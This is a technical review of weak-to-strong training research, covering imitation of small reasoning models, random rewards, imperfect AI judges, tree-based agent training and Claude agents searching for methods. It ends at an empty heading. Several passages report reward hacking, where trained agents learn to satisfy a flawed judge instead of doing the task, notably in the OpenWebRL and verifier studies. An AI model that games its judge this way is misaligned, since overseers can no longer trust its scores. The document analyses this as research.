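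It is doubtful whether the classifier works on mathematics. The paper concludes that it generalizes across tasks and difficulties, based on the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance. The classifier trained on ARC scored 89% on other science questions and 79 to 80% on the other two tasks, but only 47.7% on GSM8K. Training it on GSM8K's correct answers raised this to 69.3%, but a developer who had those answers could train the student on them directly.

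## Learning long reasoning from small reasoning models

The solutions in these mathematics experiments were mostly short, whereas reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of words of working, called a trace, before they answer. Developers usually train this behavior with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts each question several times and a program rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer. This is expensive for a large model. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large model can skip RLVR by imitating a small model already trained with it.

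### Imitating a small model's traces

The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which another project had trained with RLVR on MATH problems. Each teacher generated one trace for every training question, and the questions came from the harder levels of MATH. The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, none of which had been trained with RLVR. Yuan and colleagues finetuned them on all of a teacher's traces, only those that ended in the right answer, or only those that ended in a wrong one. For the ceiling, they used the same student trained with RLVR.

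The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, for the 7B student.

| Model | 0.5B teacher | 1.5B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 32.2 | 59.0 |
| Student before training | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Student imitating all traces | 52.0 | 71.2 |
| Student imitating traces with right answers | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| Student trained with RLVR | 80.2 | 80.2 |

The abstract's 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning is the PGR, (79.0 − 59.0)/(80.2 − 59.0), of the student that imitated the 1.5B teacher's traces with correct answers. Selecting those traces requires the same answer key that RLVR uses. Without the answer key, PGR was 0.58.

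Training with the 0.5B teacher and no filtering made the student 8.2 points worse. PGR was still 0.41 because it is measured from the teacher's score, which was 28 points below the student's starting score. Measured from the student's starting score, the recovery was −0.41.

Training the 7B student to imitate correct answers from the 1.5B teacher took about 1/25 as long as training it with RLVR. The student trained by imitation scored about 1.4 points higher on average across five benchmarks, but one of those points comes from a two-question lead on AMC, a 40-question competition test. The training time for imitation also excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

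### Traces that end in a wrong answer

The averages below cover all five benchmarks: MATH-500, AMC, OlympiadBench, Minerva (undergraduate science and mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond.

| Student and teacher | Teacher | Student before | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B from 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14B from 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
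| 32B from 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Student models trained only on reasoning that ended in wrong answers improved by 13 to 17 points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than whether the answer is right.

One of their examples suggests a less surprising reading, that a trace can count as wrong even though nearly every step in it is worth imitating. The problem was to find the last digit of a number that counts chains of nested sets. The teacher correctly reduced the problem to the sum 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰, found the last digit of nine of the ten terms, and got the other wrong. Before training, the student had written a few lines of Python that it could not run and made up the output. After training, it used the teacher's method without the mistake.

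Some of the improvement probably came from the student presenting its answers better. The untrained 7B student scored 14% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of its answers must have been unusable. After training on wrong answers, it scored 36%.

Correctness matters more when the teacher is worse. Filtering out wrong answers raised the 7B student's MATH-500 score by 7.8 points with the 1.5B teacher and by 17.2 points with the 0.5B teacher. Building the wrong-answer set also requires an answer key, and the set contains the questions that were hardest for the teacher, so the comparison varies question difficulty as well as correctness.

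### A weak teacher with a skill the student lacks

In OpenAI's design, the supervisor and the student have had the same kind of training but differ in size. Here, only the teacher had learned to reason at length, and this skill mattered more than the teacher's size. On MATH-500, the 7B student reached 71.2% after imitating the 1.5B reasoning model and 67.2% after imitating a 32B model that had not been trained with RLVR.

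The study is partly one of ordinary teaching, because the 7B and 14B teachers were about 15 points more accurate on average than the students they taught. The 1.5B teacher and the 7B student started level in accuracy, and the student's rise to 45.6% after training on unfiltered traces is the clearest case of a student going well beyond its teacher.

The 14B student that imitated all of the 7B teacher's traces only caught up with its teacher. The paper still reports an average recovery of 52.6% for this pair, because it averages five ratios. On AMC, the teacher scored 65.0%, the RLVR ceiling 60.0% and the student 57.5%. Although the student did worse than both, its recovery comes out as 150%. Averaging the accuracies first, as Mallen and colleagues did with their probes, gives a PGR of about −0.1.

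### Rewards with no information in them

If traces with wrong answers work nearly as well as unfiltered ones, the student may need very little from its supervisor. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of this in *Spurious Rewards* by rewarding a model at random.

They trained with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. The model makes a group of attempts at a question. GRPO then measures how far each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ lies from the group's average reward *m*, in units of the group's standard deviation *s*:

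$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets an *A* of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a coin toss decides the rewards, every attempt's expected *A* is zero, so one would expect the model to learn nothing.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the smallest student in Yuan and colleagues' study, started at 49.4% on MATH-500 in this experiment and improved with every reward:

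| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly failed to improve or got worse under the same uninformative rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only when correct answers were rewarded. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data cutoff, where the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

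Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to the model's habit of writing Python in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, though it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with Python to over 90%. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points.

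The revised version of the paper, from February 2026, attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in an update. According to Shao and colleagues, clipping favors whatever the model was already likely to do. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's starting probability in either direction. A token at 50% can drift to 40% or 60% before clipping pushes it back. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping corrects only downward drift. In runs without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain.

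This result weakens the imitation study's evidence about its 7B student. Training with random rewards brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 70.8% on MATH-500. Yuan and colleagues got 71.2% with all of the 1.5B teacher's traces and 70.2% with only the wrong ones. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since the same untrained model scored 49.4% in one study and 60.2% in the other. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu listed *Spurious Rewards* among several papers whose starting scores differ from official or standardized ones. But a score near 70% is weak evidence that the student learned any mathematics from its teacher. The 79.0% from traces with right answers, which were selected using an answer key, is stronger evidence.

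### Memorized problems or dormant ability

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both scored zero on a benchmark released in 2025. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Training with correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards produced little or no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

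Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that spurious rewards can also help when the test hasn't leaked. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards and replaced the questions with random tokens, which left no problems to memorize. Accuracy on held-out questions still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't confined to one model family.

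Weak-to-strong experiments lack a control for gains that come from training with no information about the task. A student can improve on its starting score this way, and a run with random rewards would measure by how much. Testing on new problems and with a second model family also helps detect such gains.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied what a model must already have to learn from poor rewards. Izmailov, a coauthor, also worked on OpenAI's 2023 experiments. The team gave a growing share of the training questions wrong reference answers. Qwen models tolerated this well on mathematics. Llama 3.2 3B did worse on test problems once half the reference answers were wrong, although its training reward rose almost as it did with clean data. This suggests that it was memorizing the wrong answers.

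Finetuning the Llama base model on explicit reasoning traces before reinforcement learning let it improve even with noisy rewards. Finetuning on the same questions with only the final solutions didn't work. The traces in Yuan and colleagues' study may therefore prepare a model to make use of weak feedback later.

### Reinforcement learning on a weaker model's verdicts

Random and corrupted rewards are artificial. A real weak supervisor would read and judge each attempt, and its mistakes would follow a pattern. Few experiments test the effect of such mistakes using a judge smaller than the student. In some work labeled "weak-to-strong", such as *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026), a weaker model suggests short steps, but a verifier still supplies the reward.

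Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran the closest test in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. In the normal version, the reward was the share of tests that passed when run. In the weak version, a language model read the program and predicted which tests would pass. They always scored the trained model on 90 other problems by running the real tests.

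| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3 4B as judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3 30B as judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

At its best, the student trained with the 4B judge had improved about half as much as with real tests (0.217 versus 0.413). This ratio differs from PGR, which would measure improvement from the 4B model's own programming score. The student peaked early and then declined while the judge's ratings kept rising. Stopping at the peak would require the real tests, the same difficulty OpenAI had with early stopping on preferences.

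Each judge had a single run, and with 90 problems the five-point decline could partly be noise, but the gap between the two judges is too large to be noise. Some of the gain over the untrained model is unrelated to the judge, because a fixed rule penalized answers without a proper block of code, and early answers often ran out of space before producing one.

Random errors did far less damage. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the real test results for a random 20% of groups, the average score stayed within a point of clean training, though given the uncertainty the loss could be about three points. Reversing a group's rewards turns each *A* into −*A*, so with a reversal probability *p* the average signal is (1 − 2*p*)*A*. At 20% this is 0.6*A*, which is weaker but has the same sign as *A*.

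*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more general condition for random errors. Let

$$J = 1 - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right})$$

A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a *J* of 0.6. The student learns if *J* is positive, though more slowly as *J* approaches zero, and gets worse if *J* is negative.

The formula assumes that the student can't influence which mistakes the judge makes. But a real judge may consistently accept a certain kind of bad answer, and reinforcement learning will then reward the student for giving such answers if it produces them often enough. The 4B judge recognized over 90% of correct programs but accepted more bad ones than the 30B judge did. Its ratings rose while the student's score fell, which is consistent with the student learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, although Plesner and colleagues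 don't claim to have shown this.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a cleaner experiment. It trained 4B models against deliberately flawed graders and tracked the models' true scores with an exact grader. As the rate of misranked answers increased, the damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with over-generous graders as with over-strict ones.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Among the results it collected, judges at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, and judges at least 92% accurate improved it. Gupta and Joshi treat these figures as a rough guide, since some judges that tested well still failed in training. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

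A judge's accuracy can also fall as the student improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That study didn't involve reinforcement learning, but a weak supervisor would face the same problem as its student got stronger during training. Testing the supervisor on the student's early answers would therefore overstate how well it can judge later ones.

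## Agents trained on a weaker agent's attempts

A weak model can help train a stronger one by attempting tasks itself instead of judging the stronger model's work. Something more reliable then scores the attempts. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* with agents, which may take many actions before it is clear whether they have succeeded.

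The agents worked in three simulations. WebShop is an online store where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request. ScienceWorld is a text-based laboratory where it runs simple experiments, such as testing whether something conducts electricity. AlfWorld is a text-based household where it finds, heats, cools and moves objects. WebShop and ScienceWorld score each attempt between 0 and 1, while AlfWorld gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

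The weak agent was Llama 2 7B and the student was Llama 2 13B. The researchers finetuned the weak agent on expert demonstrations, then had it attempt each training task several times. They varied the sampling settings so that it would succeed in some attempts and fail in others.

### Merging the attempts into a tree

In a made-up WebShop example of the method, the weak agent tries five times to buy a medium green waterproof jacket for under $60.

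| Attempt | Search | What the agent did next | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "green waterproof jacket" | Opened jacket A, chose green and medium, bought it | 1.0 |
| 2 | "green waterproof jacket" | Opened jacket A, bought it without choosing a color or size | 0.5 |
| 3 | "green waterproof jacket" | Opened jacket B, which isn't waterproof, chose green and medium, bought it | 0.6 |
| 4 | "jacket" | Opened jacket C, bought it | 0.2 |
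| 5 | "jacket" | Paged through the results until it ran out of steps | 0.0 |

The method merges attempts while they follow the same path. The first three attempts share a search, and the first two also share the click on jacket A, so the three form one branch that splits at the search results and again at jacket A. The last two form another branch. Steps merge only if the agent took exactly the same action after seeing similar text, so a search for "waterproof green jacket" would start a new branch.

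The average score of the attempts that pass through a branch can then serve as that branch's value. The specific search has a value of 0.7 and the vague one 0.1. Opening jacket A has a value of 0.75 and opening jacket B 0.6.

### Learning from the tree

One way to train the student is Tree DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs of attempts that start the same way and then diverge. At jacket A, the agent picks a color and size in the chosen continuation and buys immediately in the rejected one. Because the earlier steps are identical, the pair isolates the decision that made the difference. Attempts 1 and 5 would be a less informative pair because they differ from the first action onward.

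The branch averages can mislead because they depend on how well the weak agent acted after the branch point. If attempt 2 had scored 0 instead of 0.5, jacket A's average would have fallen to 0.5, below jacket B's 0.6. The student would then learn to prefer jacket B, which isn't waterproof. Ye and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for Tree DPO assumes that some better policy ranks every pair the way the tree does. A misleading pair like this one would undermine that assumption.

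The other way uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. The search repeatedly walks from the start of the tree to the end of an attempt. Wherever the tree splits, it takes the branch with the highest value of

$$\frac{r}{n} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

Here *r* is the total reward from earlier walks through the branch, *n* is the number of those walks, *N* is the number of walks that reached the split, and γ controls how strongly the search favors rarely visited branches. Suppose eight of ten walks went to jacket A, with an average reward of 0.875, and two went to jacket B, with an average of 0.6. With γ = 1, the values are 1.41 for A and 1.67 for B, so the next walk goes to B even though A has the higher average so far.

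After many walks, the method follows the branch with the highest average reward at each split, and the student learns to imitate the resulting path, which is attempt 1 in the example. Tree search is less likely to mislead than plain averaging because it returns more often to the better continuation after jacket A, which raises A's average.

The search selects one of the existing attempts, although Ye and colleagues describe it as combining the best steps into a new path. Attempts merge in the tree only while their actions are identical, so any complete path repeats the actions of a single attempt. Each task has between three and ten scored attempts, and a program could just keep the highest-scoring one. The paper's main comparison doesn't include this baseline.

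### Scores and PGR

The table shows average reward multiplied by 100.

| Agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak 7B agent, trained on demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong 13B model, trained on demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Same, then DPO on its own attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Student, Tree DPO | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
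| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The researchers set the ceiling by training the strong model on demonstrations and then using DPO to make it prefer expert trajectories to its own. The student trained with tree search has a PGR of 0.88 on WebShop, 1.08 on ScienceWorld and 0.89 on AlfWorld. For Tree DPO, the PGR is 0.54, 0.90 and 0.79, respectively.

A PGR above 1 is possible here because the expert demonstrations aren't necessarily the best way to do a task, and the student's training used scores that demonstrations alone don't provide. The ScienceWorld result depends on the number of attempts in each tree. The student scored 57.6 with five attempts, 58.2 with six and 54.9 with seven, and the main table uses the highest score. An extra attempt can't make the best of the others worse, so the drop at seven probably comes from noise or a flaw in how the method picks a path.

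The AlfWorld scores correspond to whole numbers of successes on the benchmark's 134 unfamiliar test tasks. The weak agent completed 60 tasks, the strong model trained on demonstrations completed 69, the student trained with tree search completed 77, and the ceiling model completed 79. The student's eight-task lead over the strong model is 6 percentage points, or about one standard error assuming the two results are independent. Its 17-task lead over the weak agent is more convincing.

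Some of the paper's text doesn't match its table. The text reports that Tree DPO improves on the weak agent by at most 4.3%, but the table shows relative gains of 13% to 34%. The 4.3% figure matches the gain over the *strong* model on WebShop. The text also reports recovering up to 39.4% of the ceiling's performance. Starting from the strong model's ScienceWorld score gives 39.4% if the student's score is 54.9, but the main table lists 55.4 for Tree DPO.

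WebShop's "success rate" is also hard to interpret. The student trained with tree search has a 99% success rate but an average reward of 56.9 out of 100, so success can't mean satisfying the whole request. It may just mean completing a purchase. In one shopping example from the paper, the strong model trained on demonstrations kept repeating wrong actions and scored 0. The Tree DPO student bought a product that met only some of the requirements and scored 0.5. The student trained with tree search looked more carefully and chose a better product.

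The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B as the student and Llama 2 13B as its supervisor. The student is smaller but is the better agent.

| Llama 3 8B trained with | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 60.8 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| Tree DPO | 62.0 | 62.7 | 61.9 |
| Tree search | 65.3 | 67.9 | 65.7 |

This comparison has no ceiling score, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) can't be calculated. Tree search again did best, scoring 4.5 to 8.4 points higher than training on demonstrations.

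### Where the true outcomes enter

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the weak agent supplies the attempts, but the simulation scores them using its own objective criteria, and those scores decide which attempts the student learns to prefer or imitate. Ye and colleagues describe their results as coming from "purely weak supervision", but the simulation has the same role as the answer key that Yuan and colleagues used to select reasoning traces. The equivalent human overseer could not do the task well but would always know whether someone else had.

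That situation is common, and the method may be useful there. But weak-to-strong generalization was meant to solve a different problem, in which the overseer can't reliably judge success.

It is also unclear how much the weak agent's attempts contribute, since the student could make its own attempts and the simulation could score those too. The closest control is DPO on the strong model's own attempts, which Tree DPO beats by 1.2, 0.5 and 2.3 points. On AlfWorld, the difference is three tasks. Tree search has a much larger lead, but the main comparison does not include tree search on the strong model's own attempts. The weak agent may still be worth using because a small model is cheaper to run.

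The paper also doesn't state explicitly whether the student had trained on expert demonstrations before it learned from the tree. The Tree DPO objective uses the weak agent as its reference model in one place and the strong model trained on demonstrations in another. DPO normally starts from its reference model, so the second version suggests that the student had already trained on the demonstrations.

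If the student started from the strong model trained on demonstrations, it began well above its supervisor, as Llama 2 70B did on grade-school mathematics. That model had already closed 35% of the gap between the weak agent and the ceiling on WebShop, 79% on ScienceWorld and 47% on AlfWorld. The tree would then account for only the remaining gains of 5.9, 4.6 and 6.0 points. If the student started without demonstrations, the result is more impressive, because a weaker agent's scored attempts would have helped it more than expert examples.

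### Using only the weak agent's verdicts

A stricter test would follow OpenAI's design and replace the simulation's scores with the weak agent's own judgments. The weak agent would first train on true scores to act and to judge whether a finished attempt succeeded. It would then attempt other tasks and estimate each attempt's chance of success, and the student would learn from trees built on these estimates. After that initial training, researchers would use true scores only for the ceiling and the final grading, not to choose the number of attempts or the stopping point.

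In the jacket example, the weak agent might fail to notice that jacket B isn't waterproof and rate attempt 3 at 1.0. The average for jacket B would then exceed the average for jacket A, and Tree DPO would train the student to repeat the mistake. This error can't occur with the simulation's scores. A run with random verdicts, like Shao and colleagues' coin-toss rewards, would serve as a control.

The student could also make the attempts itself while the weak agent only judges them. This is closer to how a developer would train a capable agent, but it lets the student exploit the judge's mistakes.

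### Coding and web agents in 2026

*SWE-growth* (2026) covers parts of this test. It trained a coding agent with help from a slightly weaker teacher, using tasks where checks had confirmed that the teacher had an advantage. On 688 repair tasks, the student improved from 195 solved to 208, while the teacher solved 192. The training still depended on true outcomes through the checks, and the gain of 13 tasks is uncertain. In a similar run with a stronger teacher, the student solved 65 tasks it had previously failed and failed 44 it had previously solved. If about as many results changed here, chance alone could easily shift the total by ten.

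In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model only criticizes the strong model's answer, which the strong model then revises. The paper tests this on reasoning and instruction-following tasks rather than agent tasks. With a 3.8B critic, a 14B model's accuracy at following instructions rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. It still rose to 68.3% with critiques that the researchers had selected, where possible, for turning a right answer into a wrong one, so much of the gain may come from having a second try. When Jin and colleagues train the strong model on this feedback, they keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct, so this method also needs true outcomes.

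*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) also mentions weak agents in its title, but it still trains on the correct targets and uses the differences between the weaker and stronger models as an extra signal.

Research on web agents more often lacks true outcomes, because many web tasks have results that a program can't check. *Weblica* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge whether its agent succeeded, and these verdicts agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared training on a model's verdicts with training on code checks in simulated environments where both were available. Agents trained on the model's verdicts alone did worst. Agents trained on code checks alone did better, although the code sometimes rejected successful attempts. Agents did best when trained on verdicts from a judge that could also see what the code had detected.

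A judge can also gather its own evidence. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier inspects the computer after an agent has finished, because screenshots can't confirm some things, such as whether an edit was saved. Its verdict is then the agent's reward. The verifier first learned from example checks whose verdicts matched outcomes confirmed by a program. OpenAI's design allows this kind of training, but for a weak-to-strong test the verifier would also have to be less capable than the agent it judges.

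In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing test. They first trained a 4B Qwen3-VL model on 412 successful trajectories from a 235B model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on live websites. A judge used the agent's final answer, action history and recent screenshots to decide whether it had succeeded. The table gives average success over three web benchmarks.

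| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 8B model, no web training | 48.0% |
| 4B agent before reinforcement learning | 52.0% |
| 4B agent, GPT-4.1 as judge | 68.4% |
| 4B agent, 8B judge trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts | 68.3% |

When the researchers used an ordinary Qwen3-VL 8B model as the judge, training rewards rose higher but the agent's real success rate was substantially lower. They call this reward hacking: the agent learned to satisfy the judge without doing the task. The judge had twice as many parameters as the agent, but the table shows that the 8B model was a slightly worse web agent than the 4B agent was at the start of this training. By that measure the judge was probably the weaker model, and its verdicts were not good enough to train on.

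An 8B judge trained on 12,500 attempts labeled by GPT-4.1 worked almost as well as GPT-4.1 and agreed with it on 89.8% of 500 other attempts. A judge that has learned to judge well can therefore supervise an agent that outperforms the judge's own base model at the task. But the labels came from a stronger model, and the agent was small. A closer test of weak-to-strong generalization would train the 8B judge on tasks with trusted outcomes and then use it to supervise a much larger agent on harder tasks.

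## Claude agents searching for better weak-to-strong methods

Agents can also do research on weak-to-strong training. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of getting as much as possible out of a strong model using only labels from a weak one. After five days, the agents' best method had recovered 97% of the performance gap on chat preferences. OpenAI's student models had usually recovered about 10% on similar data, though with other models and a narrower range of methods.

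The problem suits automation because a program can score every attempt. Leike (2026), a coauthor, wrote on X that most alignment research is less clearly defined and takes research taste to evaluate. He said the team chose this problem because progress on it would let agents work on less clearly defined problems, where people can give only weak supervision.

### The task and the human baseline

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion. Wen and colleagues picked this pair because the gap between the two models is large, the teacher still beats random guessing, and each finetuning run takes less than two hours.

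The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test used new pairs from both datasets, along with two public benchmarks for reward models, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so the score also reflects accuracy under distribution shift.

The agents never saw the correct labels for the student's training data or the test data. They could send their predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, with code for the existing methods and tools for training models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code.

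Two of the authors had first spent seven days tuning four earlier approaches:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about;
- drawing out the strong model's own judgments without any labels;
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. If the teacher picked the better answer 60% of the time and the ceiling were 75%, those scores would mean accuracies of about 63.5% and 74.6%.

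In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this a "bounded human comparison", and the bounds favor the agents. The two researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started from the researchers' code. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours in total. The result is good evidence that $18,000 of agent time can add a lot to a week of human tuning. It is weaker evidence of how the agents compare with researchers given the same freedom and number of attempts.

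People also gave the agents some direction. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents got no suggestions. They soon converged on similar ideas, mostly forms of self-training, and scored almost three times the human baseline, which would put their score a little under 0.7. Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference could be luck.

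More detailed guidance seemed to hurt the agents' performance. In preliminary runs, they did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a long list of ready-made ideas. Without a fixed workflow, they tended to test an idea's main assumption in a small experiment before starting a full training run.

### Using consistency as a training signal

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97.

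The 0.93 method starts from the fact that a model can see the same two answers in either order. If it gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, it should give B a 10% chance when B comes first. Models often break this rule, for example by favoring whichever answer they read first. Checking the rule takes no labels, so the method can use it on any pair:

1. Show the strong model every training pair in both orders and record its internal activations. At each layer, fit a simple probe that looks for a direction along which the two orders give opposite and confident answers. Keep the layer where the probe fits best.
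2. This direction may separate better answers from worse ones, but the probe can't tell which end is which. Choose the end that agrees with the teacher on most pairs.
3. Give each pair a weight. Where the probe and the teacher agree, use the higher of their two confidences. Where they disagree, use a weight close to zero, since one of them must be wrong.
4. Draw a new training set according to these weights and finetune the strong model on the teacher's labels for one pass.
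5. Improve the model further with an evolution strategy, a search by trial and error. Shift some of the finetuned weights in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, score both versions on 200 unlabeled training pairs, and move toward the better one. Repeat this many times.
6. Run the whole procedure with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

In step 5, the score for a version of the model is the average over pairs of

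$$\big(1 - |p_1 - (1 - p_2)|\big)\times|2p_1 - 1|$$

*p*₁ is the model's probability that the answer shown first is better, and *p*₂ is the same probability after the answers swap places. The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. A model with *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.2 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model that always favors the answer shown first, with both probabilities at 0.9, scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A model that always answers 50% is perfectly consistent but scores zero because its confidence factor is zero.

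The formula doesn't measure which answer is better, so a model that reliably prefers the worse answer scores as well as one that reliably prefers the better answer. The only safeguard is the teacher, which chooses the direction in step 2 and supplies the labels in step 4. The finer distinctions come from the student, which helps explain how it can far outperform a teacher that is often wrong.

The method therefore depends on whether the distinction the student draws most consistently is the one people care about. A preference for longer answers is also perfectly consistent, because changing the order of the answers doesn't change which one is longer. If the teacher favors length too, its labels won't correct the mistake.

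### Estimating when the teacher is wrong

Another method, which scored 0.78, tries to infer the correct label from two unreliable sources. The first is the strong model before any finetuning. The method shows it each pair of answers in both orders, under several differently worded prompts, and compares the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B". The average preference serves as a prior, or initial estimate, of which answer is better. The more the preference varies between prompts, the less weight the method gives this prior.

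The second source is the teacher. The method estimates how often the teacher says "A" when A is better and how often it says "A" when B is better. These rates can differ from pair to pair, depending on the teacher's confidence, the strong model's preference, how stable that preference is, and whether the two models agree. With no correct labels available, the method picks the rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable. Bayes' rule then combines the two sources:

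$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{label})}{P(B \mid \text{label})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{label} \mid A)}{P(\text{label} \mid B)}$$

Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better and the teacher picks B. On pairs like this one, the teacher is estimated to pick B 25% of the time when A is better and 65% of the time when B is better. The odds for A are then (0.7/0.3) × (0.25/0.65) = 0.90, or a probability of 47%, so the two sources almost cancel out. If the teacher were barely better than chance, picking B 45% of the time when A is better and 50% of the time when B is better, the probability of A being better would be 68%, close to the strong model's original 70%.

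The student trains on these estimates instead of the original labels. Its predictions should now be better than the untrained model's, so the method uses them to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and compute new labels, and does this twice.

Both models contribute to every label here, and the student can overrule the teacher where the teacher seems unreliable. But like agreement filtering in mathematics, the method can't detect a mistake that both models make.

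### Selecting labels that fit the student's representations

A third method, with a PGR of 0.75, leaves the teacher's labels alone and discards half of the training pairs. A frozen copy of the strong model turns each pair into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pairs with similar content tend to get similar embeddings. The method then rates each pair on four points:

- whether a simple classifier trained on other pairs can predict this pair's weak label from its embedding;
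- whether the pairs with the most similar embeddings have the same weak label;
- whether many other pairs lie close by;
- whether the teacher was moderately confident, ideally giving one answer about 89%.

It puts the four ratings on a common scale, takes their weighted sum, and keeps the top-scoring half of the pairs, with equal numbers of "A" and "B" labels. The student then trains on these pairs in the ordinary way. It learns which answer is better entirely from the teacher's labels, and its own representations are used to select which of those labels it trains on.

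Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", meaning that people would probably not have thought of it. It should work well against random errors, since a label that contradicts all its neighbors stands out, but systematic errors are harder to catch. If the teacher rates long answers too highly and the embeddings record length, labels based on length will be easy to predict and will match their neighbors, so the filter may even be more likely to keep them. The 2023 experiments had already shown that students copy systematic errors most readily.

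The last two methods are simpler. One, which scored 0.68, trains the student on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on the full set with smaller updates. The other, which scored 0.62, measures how much the student's error on each example falls during training, treats examples that never improve as noise, and softens their labels.

The 0.68 result is puzzling because the researchers had already tuned a method that trains on confident labels, and nothing they tuned scored above 0.23. Adding a second phase on the remaining data seems too small a change to triple the recovery. The second phase may matter a lot on this dataset, or much of the difference may come from how many versions the agents could try.

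### Tuning against the test set

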